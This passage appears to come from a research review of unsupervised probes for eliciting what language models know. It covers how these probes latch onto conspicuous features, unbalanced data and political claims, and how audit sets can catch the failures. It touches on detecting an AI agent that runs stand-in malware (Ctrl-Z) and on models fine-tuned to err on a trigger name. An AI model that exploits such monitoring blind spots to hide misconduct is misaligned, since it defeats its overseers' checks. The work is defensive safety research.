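| Principal components | Differences between paired answers | The direction along which they vary most |
| Easy-to-hard probe | External labels for comparisons of numbers | A linear probe |
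| Ceilings | External labels for the task itself | A prompt with true examples, or a linear probe |

None of these is a self-labelled probe. Bootstrapping uses self-labels without a probe, and the two label-free probes ignore the model's answers.

The comparison favours the label-free probes in two ways. Canavan and colleagues gave each probe whichever sign had the higher AUROC, much as Burns and colleagues had done. They also chose the layer where contrast-consistent search did best on unmodified mathematics data. Both choices require true labels. A self-labelled probe gets its sign from the model's answers instead, but that sign is wrong if most of the answers are wrong.

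### A feature more conspicuous than truth

For the first test, Canavan and colleagues showed the model two solutions to each GSM8K problem, one correct and one incorrect, and added a distracting feature to one of them, chosen at random. In one version, the prompt reported that a professor had given the same answer as that solution. In another, the solution had extra exclamation marks and other punctuation. In a third, it was written in the past or future tense. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt included the professor's answer. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the extra punctuation, and within 2 points with the changed tense.

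Canavan and colleagues also used datasets where the competing feature occurs naturally. One of these, LIAR, contains comments by politicians and others, labelled for factual correctness and for political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt was about factual correctness, the outputs of every method except ensembles of principal components matched political leaning better than correctness. Many of the claims may have been too obscure for the 8-billion-parameter model, which would explain low accuracy but not why the outputs followed political leaning.

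Civil Comments, a collection of comments on news sites, gave a similar result. With a prompt about whether a comment was sexually explicit, nearly all the methods tracked toxicity at least as well as explicitness. Bootstrapping was the exception, so it does not always amplify the wrong feature.

The cause is clearest for principal components. Suppose that the difference between the two hidden states of each pair has a truth component of 1 or −1 and a professor component of 3 or −3, and that the professor is right half the time. The variances are 1 and 9, so the first principal component tracks the professor's opinion and has an AUROC of 0.5 for truth. Contrast-consistent search can fail in the same way because, as *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves, arbitrary features can satisfy its consistency requirement. In bootstrapping, the conspicuous feature can have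 the same effect as the largest city. If the first answers tend to follow it, the next prompt presents it as the rule.

A self-labelled probe could avoid the problem if the model's answers don't depend on the professor's opinion. With the same hidden states, if the answers are right 80% of the time and unrelated to the professor's opinion, the difference of means has a truth component of 0.6 − (−0.6) = 1.2 and a professor component of 0. If the answers are instead right 60% of the time and match the professor's opinion 80% of the time, the components are 0.4 and 3.6, so the probe mostly detects the professor's opinion.

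This is an inference from how the probe works, but the LIAR result shows how the problem could arise. The zero-shot answers on LIAR also followed political leaning, and an experimenter would use those answers as self-labels. Instruction-tuned models, which Canavan and colleagues did not test, might answer the question as asked more often.

### Unbalanced training sets

An experimenter looking for rare failures may have a training set with almost no failures in it. This should be a particular problem for contrast-consistent search and principal components, because both first subtract the averages of the Yes and No versions.

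Suppose that a Yes version has a truth component of t when the solution is correct and −t when it is not. If a fraction q of the solutions is correct, the average component is (2q − 1)t. After subtraction, correct solutions have 2(1 − q)t left and incorrect ones −2qt, so the variance is

4q(1 − q)t²

This is t² when half the solutions are correct and about 0.04t² when 99% are. It is zero when all or none are correct, and the probe can then find only other features.

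On GSM8K, Canavan and colleagues found that both probes did much worse when every training solution was correct than with a balanced set, as the formula predicts. Contrary to the formula, the probes did as well as with a balanced set, or better, when every solution was incorrect. This may be because wrong solutions vary in how obviously wrong they are, so their hidden states still differ along the truth direction, but nobody has tested this explanation.

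The second dataset, Ctrl-Z, consists of sequences of ten computer commands. In some of them, an AI agent downloads and runs a harmless stand-in for malware. With training sets that were 99% or 100% safe, only the easy-to-hard probe in the 70-billion-parameter model ranked safe sequences above malicious ones with an AUROC of more than 0.75, reaching 0.87. The share of safe sequences in the training set cannot affect this probe, because it learns only from comparisons of numbers. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it reached 0.67, while contrast-consistent search reached 0.75 when half of its training sequences were malicious.

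These data have other problems besides imbalance. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a post about the work, attributes the low scores on balanced data to conspicuous features such as length. The ceilings may also be too high. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but none in the malicious ones, so a probe trained on true labels could learn to recognise that model.

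Bootstrapping has difficulty with rare cases. If a prompt must contain 64 examples labelled malicious and only 10 of the 1,000 available sequences are malicious, at least 54 of the 64 labels are wrong.

The formula above does not apply to a self-labelled probe, which does not need the subtraction. But if every training statement is true and the model labels them all correctly, the hard labels are identical and as useless as those from Qwen3-0.6B. Regression on the margin would still be possible, but it would fit differences in the model's confidence among true statements, which may have little to do with what separates true statements from false ones.

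### Confidence about normative claims

Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims that have no objective answer, such as that the right to bear arms should be recognised as fundamental to personal liberty. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and political claims scores in between. They measured this with

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²]

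G is the set of scores for the mathematics solutions, P is the set for the political claims, and μ is the mean of each group. If half the solutions score 3 and half score −3, Var(G) is 9. Relative confidence is then 100% when every political claim scores 0, and 50% when the political claims are also split between 3 and −3. When every political claim scores 6, relative confidence is 33%, because the method is mainly distinguishing political claims from mathematics solutions.

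Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but every method without true labels for the task had a relative confidence below 60%. Contrast-consistent search scored low because it separated the two subjects. Bootstrapping scored low because, although it ranked the mathematics well, it came to mark all politically liberal answers as correct.

Bootstrapping may explain that outcome. The model can answer only True or False, so every political claim gets a label, and each label becomes evidence for the next. Labelling claims by political leaning is an easy way to make the labels consistent, so a small initial lean towards liberal answers could grow until it determined every label. The ceilings avoided this because they allowed for uncertainty. The prompt with true examples marked normative claims "indeterminate", and the supervised probe had a target of 0.5 for them.

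Self-labelled probes have the first part of this problem, since forcing the model to answer gives a normative claim a margin, as it does for any other claim. If the answers followed political leaning, a probe trained on these margins would partly learn that leaning. The second part, the growth of a lean from round to round, happens only when the answers are fed back. Collecting self-labels once should therefore do less damage than bootstrapping, but Canavan and colleagues did not test that.

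Mixing school mathematics with politics is artificial, as they acknowledge, and makes the two subjects unusually easy to separate. A mix of settled and open scientific questions would be a more realistic test.

### Ensembles and easy labels

Canavan and colleagues also tested two possible remedies. The first combines many probes, in the hope that at least some of them track truth. They took 128 or 256 random directions or principal components and added up their scores. In one version, they gave each new probe a weight of 1 if it agreed with the existing ensemble on more than half of the examples and −1 otherwise. If more of the probes respond to the professor than to truth, the resulting ensemble tracks the professor.

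The second remedy adds easy labelled data, which again consists of comparisons of numbers. One method trained a single probe with the contrast-consistent loss on the hard data and the ordinary loss on the easy data. Another weighted each probe in an ensemble in proportion to e^((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1), with AUROC measured on the easy data. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 then gets about 55 times the weight of one that performs at chance.

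These methods sometimes helped, but no method did reliably well on all three challenges. Only the ensembles of principal components followed factual correctness more than political leaning on LIAR. They did not avoid toxicity on Civil Comments, and one of them, weighted by easy data, ranked the mathematics solutions poorly in the mixed test.

Easy labels looked more promising in an earlier experiment. Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, fine-tuned models to judge sums correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained Bob. They trained probes on Alice's easy sums and tested them on Bob's hard ones. The average AUROC was 0.81 for the difference of means and 0.71 for contrast-consistent search. When they trained contrast-consistent search on all of Alice's and Bob's sums, its average fell to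 0.53, even with true labels to set its sign. Being able to choose trustworthy training examples therefore mattered a great deal, even for contrast-consistent search, which trains without labels.

Alice's easy sums resemble Bob's hard ones much more than number comparisons resemble politics or computer commands. Garg found that the wording of such comparisons almost gives away the answer, which is another reason to want a better easy dataset. However, Canavan and colleagues saw similar results in early mathematics experiments when they added other simple datasets.

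### Unnoticed failures and audit sets

Someone using these methods on questions nobody can check could not measure accuracy as the tests above do. They would see confident scores, labels that agree with one another, and good results on older benchmarks, but a method that has found political leaning rather than the truth could produce all three. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method meant to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways people miss could fail without anyone noticing until after the harm has occurred.

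An experiment by Mahbub and colleagues shows that coherence is a poor substitute for accuracy. They took the three countries where ICM predicted survey opinions worst, replaced the labels of the least certain questions with true ones, and ran the search again. Four true labels per country raised accuracy in all three, by more than 30 percentage points for Nigeria, but the coherence scores fell.

Checks on probes have the same limit. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) measures whether a contrast-consistent probe gives coherent outputs for a statement and its opposite. A probe that scores the harmful statement higher in every pair can pass as easily as one that scores the safe statement higher.

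An audit set is a small collection of externally labelled examples that the experimenter uses only to test the trained probe. Even a very small one can detect a reversed probe. A probe that is 80% accurate has about a 0.3% chance of getting 10 or fewer of 20 audit statements right, so a score that low suggests that something is seriously wrong. An audit of 100 statements can also detect a 15-percentage-point drop in accuracy, but not a 3-point drop.

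What else an audit can find depends on which statements it contains.

- **Conspicuous features.** The audit needs cases where the suspected feature and the truth disagree. If a probe is right on 48 of 50 problems where the professor is right and on 10 of 50 where the professor is wrong, it is following the professor. The overall accuracy of 58% would show a problem but not its cause.
- **Rare cases.** If 1% of command sequences are malicious, a random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of containing none. The experimenter has to add known attacks or label the sequences with the most extreme scores. Accuracy on such a sample no longer estimates accuracy on the whole dataset.
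- **Normative claims.** The labels need a third value for claims without a right answer, so that confident scores for them count as errors.

The same few labels can be more useful if they also go into training, but then they can't serve as the audit. For Nigeria, accuracy reached 70% when Mahbub and colleagues obtained true training labels for the questions ICM was least certain about, compared with 42% for randomly chosen questions. Choosing the least certain questions would be a mistake in an audit, because conspicuous features can produce errors with high confidence.

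An audit set contains only questions that people can answer, so it leaves out the ones these methods are meant for. A probe that tracks what educated people believe would pass an audit labelled by educated people. To distinguish it from a probe that tracks the truth, the audit needs questions that most people get wrong but that experts, experiments or later events have settled.
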